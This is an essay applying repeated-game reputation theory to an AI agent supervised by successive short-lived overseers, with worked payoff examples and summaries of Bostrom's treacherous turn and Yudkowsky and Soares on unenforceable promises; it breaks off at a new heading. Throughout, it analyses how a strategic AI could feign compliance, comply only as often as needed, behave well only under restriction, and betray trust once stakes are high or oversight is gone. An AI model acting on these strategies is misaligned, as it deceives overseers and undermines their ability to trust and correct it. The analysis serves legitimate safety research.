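# Patient AI agents and short-lived human overseers in repeated games

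## The repeated game between an AI and its successive overseers

In a repeated game, the same interaction recurs, so what a player does today can change how others treat it tomorrow. Since the 1980s economists have studied a version in which one player stays for the whole game while its opponents change, as when a firm serves a stream of customers who each buy once. An AI system under human supervision can be in the firm's position. It may run for years under officials, managers or users who each deal with it briefly, and its conduct under one of them may affect how much freedom the next one allows it.

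The theory bears on when a patient AI gains by behaving well early and which forms of oversight remove that gain. An AI that complies because it benefits from doing so can look, for a long time, just like one that would comply anyway.

The idea that a long-lived party can earn the trust of a series of short-lived ones predates its mathematical analysis. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, found it in Herbert Simon's 1951 account of employment and in later work on manufacturers' reputations for quality, but knew of no general analysis before their own. Applications to AI are recent and few. According to *Trust or Check?* (2026), models of AI governance had typically treated a user's trust as a one-off decision to adopt a system. That paper and *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) both define trust as reduced monitoring and study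 how it evolves in repeated dealings. Two other papers are closer to the economists' set-up. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses an AI agent that reports its confidence in a task and a user who then delegates the task or does it herself. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies agents that sell services under identities they can discard. None of these papers is about an official who inherits an AI system from her predecessor, so the theory for that case rests mainly on theorems about firms and customers.

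### A single round

Suppose an AI agent maintains software for a public agency. In each period, the official in charge either delegates, letting the agent deploy its changes without her approval, or restricts, requiring her approval for each one. The agent either complies, doing the work as she wants, or exploits, taking a private gain at her expense, for example by skipping tests she asked for. Each side chooses before seeing the other's choice.

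| | AI complies | AI exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer delegates | AI 2, overseer 3 | AI 3, overseer 0 |
| Overseer restricts | AI 0, overseer 2 | AI 1, overseer 1 |

The numbers come from the "product-choice game" that *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) uses to introduce the subject. In that game, a firm chooses how hard to work and a customer chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one. Economists call the single interaction the stage game. The AI's payoffs measure whatever its choices tend to promote, and the mathematics does not require any assumption about feelings or desires.

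Delegation is worth 2 to the AI, and exploiting adds 1 whether the overseer delegates or restricts, so the AI exploits if only this round counts. The overseer's best choice depends on the probability *p* she gives to compliance. Delegating earns her 3*p* on average, and restricting earns her 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, so delegating is at least as good when *p* ≥ 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because, compared with restricting, delegating earns her 1 more if the AI complies and 1 less if it exploits.

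In a single round, the overseer can work out that the AI will exploit, so she restricts, and both sides earn 1. This is the only equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both would prefer delegation with compliance, which gives the AI 2 and the overseer 3, but the AI's promise to comply is not credible because it would earn 3 by breaking it after she delegated.

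If the AI can publicly bind itself to a rule before the overseer chooses, it can get her to delegate by committing to comply, which earns it 2. If it instead commits to complying at random slightly more than half of the time, she still delegates, and the AI earns just under 2.5 on average while her payoff drops from 3 to about 1.5. The AI's commitment payoff is what it earns from its best public rule, given that overseers respond to the rule. Economists also call this the Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied leaders and followers in 1934. In this game, this payoff is 2 if the rule must specify a single action and 2.5 if the rule can specify probabilities.

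### Long-lived and short-lived players

A long-lived player stays for the whole repeated game and cares about later periods. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. If its payoffs in successive periods are u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, its payoff from the whole game is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor in front puts the total on the same scale as a single period's payoff, so earning 2 in every period forever is worth 2. A patient player has δ near 1. The first ten periods carry about 65% of the total weight at δ = 0.9, but only about 10% at δ = 0.99. δ can also account for the risk of retirement. An AI that values all periods of its service equally, but has a 5% chance of being retired after each one, should choose as if δ were 0.95.

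A short-lived player cares only about the current period. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) treats a series of people who each play once as interchangeable with a single very impatient player. In either case, the overseer picks whatever is best for her now, given what she expects the AI to do.

The head of an agency can be a short-lived overseer even when the agency itself lasts. An extreme case is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's body for testing AI systems. Collin Burns left as its head in under a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*, 2026), and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November 2026 the center still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Whoever heads an agency makes its decisions,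 and if she answers only for the results of her own term, she will not take the agency's long-term future into account.

An overseer who leaves soon may still care about what happens afterward. An official who would accept a worse year in office to spare her successors trouble counts as long-lived in the theory, however short her tenure. A contractor who is paid by the job and will not return is a clearer case of a short-lived player. Users can count as short-lived even if they stay. Arghal and colleagues note that their one short-sighted user is equivalent to a very large population of lasting, anonymous users who all see the same public information. No single user in that population can influence the AI's later conduct by what she does today, so she may as well judge today's task on its merits.

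The overseers' short-sightedness limits which outcomes are possible. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is each side's best action whatever the other does, a short-lived player always cheats, so the long-lived player cheats too. Trust can arise in the present game because an overseer who expects the AI to comply wants to delegate, even if she will never meet it again. In one respect, though, short-lived overseers are easier to win over than lasting ones, because they have no future punishment to fear. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that a long-lived opponent may be sure that the other player will behave well and still refuse to act on that belief, because she fears that doing so will trigger punishment later.

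### Types and beliefs

So far the overseer has known what kind of AI she faces. In practice she may not, and the theory represents her uncertainty with types. A strategic type chooses whatever maximises its own discounted payoff, while a commitment type follows a fixed rule regardless of incentives. The most important commitment type in this game always complies, but overseers may also allow for one that always exploits, one that alternates between complying and exploiting, or one that complies until some date and exploits from then on. Writers on AI call this last pattern a treacherous turn.

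Whether a player counts as a commitment type or a strategic player depends partly on how we describe it. Mailath and Samuelson observe that a player who earns 1 for one action and 0 for any other will always take that action. An AI trained to have compliance as its only goal would therefore count as a commitment type, even though it pursues a goal like any other agent.

Overseers start with a prior belief, the probability they assign to each type before seeing any conduct. The AI's reputation is the probability they currently assign to its being a commitment type, here the type that always complies. They use Bayes' rule to update this probability on new evidence. *Lecture 9* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the form of the rule for this setting, in which the reputation after the AI complies equals the old reputation divided by the probability that overseers had assigned to compliance.

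If overseers start with a 10% prior that the AI is the type that always complies, and expect a strategic AI to comply half of the time, they put the chance of compliance at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is already enough for them to delegate. If the AI complies, its reputation rises from 10% to 0.1/0.55, or about 18%. If it complies for three more periods and overseers still expect a strategic AI to comply half of the time, its reputation rises to 31%, 47% and then 64%. A single exploitation reduces it to zero, because the type that always complies never exploits.

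How much each period of compliance raises the AI's reputation depends on what overseers expect of a strategic AI. If they are certain that a strategic AI would also comply for now, they learn nothing from compliance about whether this AI is strategic, and its reputation stays at 10% however long it complies. They would still delegate throughout, because a short-lived overseer cares only about what the AI will do in her own period.

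### When overseers know that the AI is strategic

Removing doubt about the AI's type shows what that doubt adds. If every overseer knows that the AI is strategic and sees everything that it and her predecessors did, past compliance is no evidence of the AI's character. Mailath and Samuelson make the same point about a firm, whose customers have no more reason to expect hard work now than they had on the first day, however often it has worked hard before. The record can still matter, because overseers can make their treatment of the AI depend on it.

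Suppose each overseer delegates if the AI has complied in every earlier period and restricts if it has ever exploited. An AI that always complies earns 2 per period. If it exploits today, it earns 3 once and 1 in every later period, a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ. Complying is therefore at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, complying yields 2 and exploiting yields 1.2. The overseers have no reason to deviate either, since each expects the AI to comply if it always has and to exploit if it ever has.

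It is also an equilibrium for overseers always to restrict and the AI always to exploit, however patient the AI is. If overseers restrict regardless of the record, complying lowers the AI's payoff by 1 each time and brings it no later benefit. Many other equilibria lie between the two. For example, overseers might restrict for the first six periods and then delegate on the terms above. An AI with δ = 0.9 then earns 1 + 0.9⁶, or about 1.53. Fudenberg and colleagues proved the general result, which for this game means that a sufficiently patient AI can earn anything from 1 to 2. It cannot earn less than 1, because it can get at least that much by exploiting in every period.

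Patience therefore makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. This range is the baseline for the gain from reputation, the extra payoff that a strategic AI can secure because overseers are unsure of its type. The baseline guarantees the AI a payoff of only 1, but Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that even slight doubt of the right kind about its type raises the guarantee close to 2.

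The upper limit of 2 is less obvious, since an AI following a public rule of complying slightly more than half the time would earn nearly 2.5. The AI cannot reach this payoff because overseers see its actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. It would exploit every time if doing so had no consequences, so it will randomise only if complying and exploiting have the same total value to it. Exploiting earns 1 more today, so worse treatment later must offset this gain. At δ = 0.9, this means losing one ninth of a point in every subsequent period.

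The AI's payoff cannot exceed 2 in any equilibrium, however patient it is, as long as δ is below 1. Let *v* be its highest equilibrium payoff. If the overseer delegates in the first period, compliance must be at least 50% likely, so the AI must be willing to comply. Its total payoff then equals what it gets by complying, which is 2 in the first period and at most *v* from then on. So *v* ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δ*v*, which simplifies to *v* ≤ 2. If the overseer restricts the AI in the first period instead, it gets at most 1 in that period, so the bound still holds.

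Fudenberg and colleagues identify two ways around this limit. One is to let others inspect the AI's randomising device after each round, so that they can check whether the AI was following the agreed odds when it exploited an overseer. The AI can then earn up to 2.5, an unusual case in which it benefits from closer inspection. The other is to drop discounting, so that the AI cares only about its average payoff over an endless future. No finite run of bad luck affects that average, so keeping the AI indifferent between its actions does not lower its payoff.

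### What the model takes for granted

The benchmark assumes that the AI lasts and that nobody knows when it will stop. If the final period is known, the AI exploits its overseer in that period regardless of what happened earlier. Complying in the second-to-last period then earns no reward, so the AI exploits its overseer then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Mailath and Samuelson note that with a fixed number of rounds and a known type, the only equilibrium that survives this reasoning repeats the single-round outcome in every round. It is also unclear what it means for software to last. When a developer puts a new model behind an old product name, the new model may or may not pursue the same goals as the old one.

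The overseers, by contrast, must be short-lived or act as if they were. An institution that could hold its officials to a rule across many terms would itself be a long-lived player, and the calculations above would not apply to it.

Each new overseer must also receive the record, and the record must stay attached to the right AI. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent can abuse its customers' trust, abandon its name and start again under another. If restarting is easy and a new name earns trust quickly, the threat of losing its reputation does little to deter the agent.

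The AI's payoff also depends on how well overseers can observe what it did. Suppose they see only a good or a bad sign, with a good sign appearing with probability *p* after compliance and with a lower probability *q* after exploitation. Mailath gives the most that a player known to be strategic can then earn as 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), which is 1.75 when *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.5. This maximum is below 2 because overseers must sometimes restrict the AI after a bad sign, even when it has complied, to deter it from exploiting them. In the model of Arghal and colleagues, the user learns how a task turned out only if she delegated it, so she gets no evidence to reconsider an agent she never trusts.

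Finally, the model assumes that no single act ends the game. An AI that exploits under delegation earns 3 in that period, and overseers can still restrict it in the next. The threat of restriction weakens as the one-time payoff from exploiting rises. At δ = 0.9, permanent restriction deters exploitation only if that payoff is at most 11. Gatta and colleagues let the payoff grow with the business that clients entrust to an agent, so a better reputation also brings a greater temptation. If exploiting once could put the AI beyond the reach of every later overseer and let it earn 3 in each period from then on, lasting compliance would be the worse choice however patient the AI was.

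## How a patient agent earns trust from short-lived partners

If everyone knows that the AI is strategic and when its service will end, it exploits its overseers in every period. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten reached a similar conclusion about a chain store, although he expected a real firm to behave differently. The modern theory of reputation grew out of attempts to resolve this paradox.

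### The chain-store paradox

The chain has branches in several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If she stays out, the chain keeps its monopoly there. If she enters, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that leaves both worse off than sharing would.

In the last town, the chain has no later rival to impress, so it shares the market, and the rival enters because she can predict this. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town in turn, as it does to each earlier period for an AI whose final period is known. Every rival therefore enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few entrants seems a sensible way to keep the others out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the odd consequence that a rival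 who has watched the chain fight every earlier entrant should still enter and expect no fight.

Their paper and a companion in the same journal issue resolved the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure what kind of firm they faced. The companion, Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), allows a small probability that the chain benefits from price wars. Milgrom and Roberts instead allow a small probability that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. In both models, if an ordinary chain shares a market once, rivals learn that it is not the tough type, and the later ones enter. While many towns remain, the loss from later entry outweighs the cost of a price war, so the chain would fight any entrant, and rivals who work this out stay away.

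Kreps and Wilson calculate that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing a tough chain keeps rivals out as long as more than ten towns remain. This threshold does not depend on the total number of towns, so a chain with enough branches earns close to its full monopoly profit per town. But a chain that discounts later profits heavily enough gives in to the first entrant.

Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the further observation that the chain may fight a rival to impress the others, even if that rival knows it is an ordinary firm. This can happen even when every rival knows, as long as each is not certain that the others do. Similarly, an official who is privately sure that an AI is strategic could still delegate to it, because she expects it to protect its standing with successors who may be less sure.

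The AI in the worked example gives up more to maintain its reputation than the chain does. The chain doesn't have to fight rivals who stay out, whereas the AI gives up 1 every time it complies. Kreps and Wilson also examined a version in which both sides choose at once and the chain always does better in the current round by not fighting, just as the AI always does better by exploiting. They found almost the same equilibrium as in the original game.

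These results depend on which commitment type the rivals think is possible. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, notes that a small chance that the chain always shares would change nothing. He also describes Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 theorem that, in finite games between long-lived players, the right commitment type can support almost any payoffs better than those of the single-round equilibrium. A more useful theorem would have to hold for many possible types at once.

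### The doubling argument

Levine and Fudenberg proved such a theorem in 1989. They asked what a strategic player would earn by following its best fixed rule in every period, rather than how it behaves in equilibrium. For the AI, this rule is to always comply. No equilibrium can give the AI less than it would earn by always complying, because it would then switch to that rule.

Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, work through the argument using the worked example's payoffs. An overseer restricts only if she thinks the chance of compliance is 1/2 or less. If the AI then complies, Bayes' rule divides its reputation by that chance, which at least doubles the reputation. If she delegates, compliance may raise the AI's reputation by less or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

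Suppose overseers start with a 1% prior that the AI is the type that always complies. If a strategic AI imitates this type, the probability overseers assign to it being that type is at least 2% after the first restriction, and this minimum doubles with each further restriction, reaching 64% after the sixth. Overseers then consider compliance more likely than not, even if they expect a strategic AI not to comply, so every later overseer delegates. Overseers can therefore restrict this AI at most six times, however long it serves.

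The AI earns 0 in each of those six periods and 2 in all the others. Early periods carry the most weight, so the AI does worst when all six restrictions come first. Its payoff is then 2δ⁶, which is about 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.06 at δ = 0.9. In Manea's general statement, the guarantee is δ^κ times the commitment payoff plus (1 − δ^κ) times the lowest payoff the player can receive while following its rule. The number κ depends on the prior but not on δ.

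The next table gives the payoff a strategic AI can secure for different priors and discount factors. Where the formula gives less than 1, the table shows 1, because the AI can secure that much by always exploiting.

| Prior that the AI always complies | Maximum number of restrictions | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1% | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
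| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| One in a million | 19 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Halving the prior allows overseers to restrict the AI roughly one more time, so even a very small prior helps a patient AI. At δ = 0.99, a 1% prior rules out the equilibrium in which overseers always restrict, but at δ = 0.9 it raises the AI's guaranteed payoff by only 0.06.

The same count applies when everyone knows which period is last. Over 100 periods without discounting, an AI that always complies earns at least 2 in 94 of them, for a total of 188. An AI known to be strategic would earn 100.

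The argument uses only the prior probability of the type that always complies, so it still holds if overseers consider any number of other types possible. For example, they may think the AI is far more likely to turn on them in its hundredth period than to always comply. They may then restrict it in that period, but if it complies, its reputation at least doubles, and the restriction counts as one of the six.

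Overseers can also be wrong about what a strategic AI would do. Wolitzky notes that they only need to respond sensibly to some strategy they attribute to it, and the AI only needs to respond sensibly to them. But they must all attribute the same strategy to it. Suppose instead that each overseer believes a strategic AI would have complied under all her predecessors and will exploit under her. She thinks both types would have complied so far, so she learns nothing from the record and restricts. The AI can then comply forever without winning delegation. The theorem excludes this case, because a successor who shared her predecessor's view would have taken the AI's compliance under that predecessor as proof that it was not strategic.

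### Rules that allow some exploitation

In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended their theorem to opponents who see only imperfect signs of what the long-lived player did. The extension also covers rules that specify the probability of each action, because a single action is only a noisy sign of those probabilities.

If overseers give some prior probability to an AI that complies at random 51% of the time, a sufficiently patient strategic AI can imitate it and secure nearly what that rule earns when overseers delegate. The table compares three rules after overseers have come to expect them. Mailath and Samuelson's example is the middle rule, complying two-thirds of the time.

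| Rule | AI's payoff under delegation | Overseer's payoff if she delegates | Overseer's payoff if she restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Comply two-thirds of the time | 2.33 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Comply 51% of the time | 2.49 | 1.53 | 1.51 |

The AI's gain from reputation is clearest under the last rule. When overseers are unsure of the AI's type, its guaranteed payoff can rise to nearly 2.5, while an AI known to be strategic can get at most 2. Fudenberg and Levine also proved an upper bound that converges to the same commitment payoff, so a very patient AI cannot do noticeably better than 2.5.

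Delegating to an AI that follows the 51% rule earns the overseer only 0.02 more than restricting it would. She does better than the 1 she gets when the AI always exploits and she always restricts, but this is because the AI complies about half of the time, and she would get nearly all of that benefit without delegating.

The guarantee of nearly 2.5 requires overseers to take seriously the possibility that the AI chooses its action in every period by tossing a slightly biased coin, regardless of incentives. This type is harder to believe in than one that always complies, which a developer might try to build. The AI would also need a very long time to establish such a reputation.

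### A limit on surprise

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, gives a shorter proof of these results that also shows how long the AI may have to wait. It works because overseers who think the AI might follow a certain rule can be badly surprised only a limited number of times if the AI does follow it.

If overseers initially give a 1% probability to the AI being a type that always complies, they will restrict an AI that does always comply at most six times. They must give an unbroken run of compliance a probability of at least 1%, because this type is certain to produce one. The probability of the whole run is the product of the probabilities they give to compliance in each period. In any period when they restrict the AI, they give compliance a probability of at most 1/2. Seven restrictions would therefore bring the product down to 1/128 or less, which is below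 1%.

When signs are noisy or the rule is random, the proof uses relative entropy to measure the error of a forecast. If outcomes really follow the probabilities *p*(*x*) and the forecaster expects *q*(*x*), her error is

d(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. The error is zero if the forecast is exactly right. It becomes large when events that happen often are ones she thought unlikely.

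Suppose a strategic AI imitates a rule that overseers gave prior probability μ. The overseers must then assign any record at least μ times its probability under the rule, so their expected forecasting errors, summed over all periods, cannot exceed −log μ (about 4.6 for a 1% prior, using natural logarithms). An overseer restricts the AI only if she thinks the probability of compliance is at most one half, so each restriction adds at least the error of a 50% forecast to the sum. Dividing −log μ by that minimum error gives an upper limit on the expected number of restrictions.

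If the AI always complies, each restriction uses up at least 0.69 of the total, which again allows six restrictions. If it complies two-thirds of the time, the minimum is only about 0.057, so overseers may restrict it about 81 times on average before they trust it. For the 51% rule, the minimum is 0.0002, which allows about 23,000 restrictions, or 63 years at one period a day. These are upper limits, and overseers might learn sooner, but the last part of the gain may require a lot of patience. With a 1% prior on the rule in question, the guarantee from the two-thirds rule exceeds 2 once δ is above about 0.998, while the 51% rule requires a δ of about 0.99999.

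Noisy observation slows learning in the same way. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, customers see a good sign two-thirds of the time after high effort and one-third of the time after low effort. If overseers see good signs at these rates after compliance and exploitation, an AI that always complies may face about 81 restrictions instead of six.

With signs this poor, an AI known to be strategic can never win trust, because in the only equilibrium it always exploits and overseers always restrict. This gives it a payoff of 1. If overseers are unsure of its type, a patient enough AI can secure nearly 2 under the same conditions. Worse observation therefore makes a reputation slower to build but more valuable to a very patient AI, though the reputation also wears away in the very long run.

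### How often the AI has to comply

A strategic AI can secure a payoff of nearly 2 by always complying, but it may have other ways to earn as much. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium behaviors in repeated games*, calculated how rarely a patient player can take the action it would most like to commit to. In their model, opponents see all past actions, and the only commitment type takes that action in every period. When measuring how often the player takes the action, they weight periods by the player's discount factor, so early periods count more than late ones.

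They reduce the question to the problem of a planner who wants the AI to comply as rarely as possible under two constraints. Each overseer must choose what is best for her, given how likely she thinks the AI is to comply. The AI must also earn at least 2 on average, since otherwise it would do better by imitating the type that always complies.

The planner's solution for the worked example combines two kinds of period. In the first kind, the AI complies half the time, which is just enough for the overseer to delegate, and earns 2.5 on average. In the second, the AI exploits, the overseer restricts, and the AI earns 1. If *q* is the share of periods of the first kind, the AI's average payoff is 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*), which reaches 2 when *q* = 2/3. The AI then complies in half of that two-thirds, or one-third of all periods.

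Li and Pei proved that if the AI is patient enough, the repeated game has equilibria in which its frequency of compliance is arbitrarily close to this minimum of one-third, or to any value between one-third and 1. The AI earns about 2 in all of these equilibria, but the overseers' average payoff falls from 3 when it always complies to 4/3 at the minimum. An AI's success in winning delegation is therefore weak evidence of how well it treats its overseers.

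In the equilibria that Li and Pei construct, overseers delegate at the start while a strategic AI randomises. The first time it exploits one of them, everyone learns that it is strategic, and its reputation falls to zero. Overseers still delegate in some stretches and restrict in others, in a balance that keeps the AI's average payoff at 2. If it departs from the expected pattern, they switch to an equilibrium that gives it a payoff of only 1. The AI would not reveal itself if that left it with less than it could earn by continuing to comply.

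Li and Pei also show how a policy can raise the minimum frequency of compliance. Suppose the agency adds 1/2 to its officials' payoff whenever they restrict. Officials then delegate only if they expect compliance at least three-quarters of the time, and the minimum rises from one-third to three-fifths. If the reward exceeds 1, however, officials restrict regardless of what they expect, and a strategic AI has no reason to comply. A greater temptation to exploit lowers the minimum: without the reward, it would fall from one-third to one-fifth if the AI's payoff from exploiting under delegation were 5 instead of 3.

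These results hold for any finite number of commitment types that follow deterministic rules, as long as one of them always complies. Li and Pei knew of no comparable result for types that randomise. The frequencies are averages over everything that could happen in an equilibrium, so one AI's record cannot confirm or refute them. Li and Pei suggest testing the theory on a chain store with many separate markets. The equivalent for AI would be many separate deployments of the same system, under overseers who do not see one another's records.

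### When every type is tempted

The guarantees so far require some chance that the AI is a type that complies regardless of incentives. In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei (2021) studied what reputation can achieve when no such type exists. Every type in his model gains by betraying trust, and the types differ only in how much they gain.

In Pei's game, a buyer first decides whether to trust a seller. If the buyer refuses, both get 0. If the buyer trusts the seller, the seller earns 1 by betraying that trust and 1 − θ by honouring it, where only the seller knows θ. Suppose the seller is an AI whose θ is either 0.2 (mildly tempted to betray) or 0.5 (strongly tempted), and the buyers are overseers who want at least a 50% chance of compliance before they trust it. If the overseers knew θ, the mildly tempted AI could earn at most 0.8 and the strongly tempted AI at most 0.5. When they do not know θ,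 the limit for the mildly tempted AI is still 0.8, but a patient, strongly tempted AI can earn up to about 0.67.

The strongly tempted type gains because overseers may mistake it for the mild type. In periods when the mild type would comply with some probability, the strongly tempted type can exploit every time and still be trusted. The mild type gains nothing from the uncertainty, because there is no type more trustworthy than itself to imitate.

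The strongly tempted type still earns less than its commitment payoff, which is 0.75 in this example. The mild type must also be willing to randomise, and it is willing only if overseers sometimes withhold trust. As the mild type's temptation shrinks towards zero, the loss from withheld trust disappears and the limit for the strongly tempted type rises to 0.75.

Without a commitment type, these payoffs are only the most the AI can earn. Pei notes that he cannot rule out low-payoff equilibria in his model, including ones in which nobody ever trusts the long-lived player. A patient AI can therefore still benefit from uncertainty about how tempted it is, but it isn't guaranteed to.

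In the best equilibria for the long-lived player, its behaviour also changes over time. Pei proves that in these equilibria, neither type always complies, always exploits or always randomises when the overseers trust it. In the equilibrium he constructs, the strongly tempted type repeatedly builds a reputation for being the mild type and then exploits the trust this earns. A run of compliance followed by exploitation therefore need not mean that the AI's goals have changed.

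### When restriction hides what the AI would have done

The doubling argument requires later overseers to see how the AI behaved even while it was restricted. They can in the worked example, because an official who has to approve each software change can still check whether the agent ran the tests she asked for. If she gives the work to someone else, her successors learn nothing about what the agent would have done.

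Levine and Fudenberg noted in 1989 that their theorem needs modification when different strategies of the long-lived player look the same to its opponents. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the problem with a "purchase game", in which a firm chooses its effort only after a customer has decided to buy. If the customer does not buy, both get 0. If she buys, high effort gives each of them 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and her -1. Customers who start with a low opinion of the firm may never buy, so its reputation never changes. In one equilibrium, the firm earns 0 forever no matter how patient it is.

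A single purchase could provide new evidence, but a short-lived customer has no reason to take a risk so that later customers can benefit from the information. Pei's trust game has the same structure, so even with commitment types its long-lived player would have no guaranteed payoff above 0. Rivals who stay out of the chain store's market also learn nothing about how it would have responded, but this is not a problem for the chain store because it wants them to stay out.

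Trust is also harder to earn if the AI can tell before it acts whether it is restricted. In the worked example, both sides choose at once, so the AI cannot comply under restriction while exploiting every overseer who delegates. If it sees the overseer's choice first, it can. Its good conduct under restriction is then equally consistent with always complying and with complying only when restricted. An overseer who thinks the second more likely would have no reason to change her mind, however much of this conduct she saw.

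## The view that early cooperation prepares a later betrayal

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough that they cannot stop it. A simple case is an AI that complies only while overseers restrict it. On this view, a long record of good conduct offers little reassurance, because an AI with hostile aims would deliberately behave well until it was strong enough.

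### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, describes an imagined long period in which automation keeps getting safer. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents as their software improves, and military robots do less unintended damage. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a far more general system and test it in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they raise its intelligence. Large industries want the project to continue, and earlier warnings have proved wrong, so the researchers release the system.

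Bostrom argues that even if smarter AI systems have been safer in every case observed so far, the pattern can still fail for the next one. An AI that understands its position and has aims that conflict with people's has a reason to cooperate while they can shut it down. That reason disappears once they no longer can, so the AI may stop cooperating without warning or provocation.

Bostrom cautions that behaving well in order to survive is not the only strategy an AI might use. It might accept being shut down if it expected its developers to give a successor similar goals. It might even malfunction in a way that misleads the engineers who examine it, so that they trust their next design more.

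The turn can also happen without a long-term plan. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably, and if it cannot yet get away with implanting them, it hides the idea until it can. Its goal never changes, and it has nothing to hide for most of its service.

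Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, still use the term for systems that appear aligned during training but show different priorities once they are deployed and capable enough.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a similar argument about agreements. They consider a young AI that people could still shut down. People let it grow into a superintelligence, and in exchange it promises to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would like.

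Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to break this promise. They doubt that it would value promise-keeping for its own sake. Humans often keep promises even when breaking them would pay, and the usual explanation is that a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep only the profitable promises. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for AI training to produce the same distaste. The AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it.

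Game theorists often make the number of rounds random so that players can't identify the last round and safely cheat in it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a player can sometimes see that the game is over, as European powers did when they broke treaties with Native American tribes who could no longer resist. An AI that could put itself beyond its overseers' reach would be choosing when the game ends.

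Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could not distinguish an AI that had bound itself to keep its word from one that was lying or mistaken about how it would later decide. They do not claim that AIs cannot bind themselves. If people could tell the difference, and would release only an AI that would keep its word, even an AI with no sense of honour would have a reason to keep it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think people are far from being able to tell. They allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, so their prediction is about what happens after punishment becomes impossible.

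### An enemy who behaves like a friend

An economic version of the argument is almost thirty years older than Bostrom's book. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, such as an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. The adviser can show that he is reliable only through his actions. An enemy therefore tells the truth while little depends on it, and lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing his credibility. Sobel also concluded, more hopefully, that the value of credibility can sustain long relationships without binding contracts.

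Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, solved a five-period case in which a board hires a political trustee. The trustee's payoffs are the same as the AI's in the worked example, and the board, like the overseers, wants at least a 50% chance of good conduct. Their solution therefore also applies to an AI that everyone knows will serve for exactly five periods. Suppose that the AI does not discount later periods and that overseers initially believe there is a one-third chance that it always complies.

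In the equilibrium they describe, a strategic AI complies in the first three periods, complies with probability 1/2 in the fourth and exploits in the fifth. The first four overseers delegate. The AI's reputation stays at one third for three periods, since both types comply, and rises to one half if it complies in the fourth. The last overseer then delegates half the time. A strategic AI earns 10 in total, compared with 5 if overseers knew its type. Salonen and Wiberg point out that the board also benefits from its ignorance, because it gets several periods of good service from someone it would never have hired if it had known his type.

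The betrayal comes late in this example because the temptation is the same in every period. In Sobel's setting, an unusually important decision can trigger it earlier. This is a reason to be cautious about trials in which an AI handles only small matters.

Later work found similar patterns. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments manage secret sources of intelligence, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in such models. Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, considers an expert who can recommend unnecessary treatments to one-time customers. He does best by always being honest if customers know he is an opportunist, but if they think he may be honest regardless of incentives, he can build a reputation for honesty and then exploit it.

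Exploitation can happen repeatedly. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy in which a sender reports truthfully until trust reaches an upper threshold, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then starts rebuilding it. Overseers who lived through one cycle could learn from it, but Bostrom's scenario is more dangerous because they would have no second chance.

### When betrayal pays

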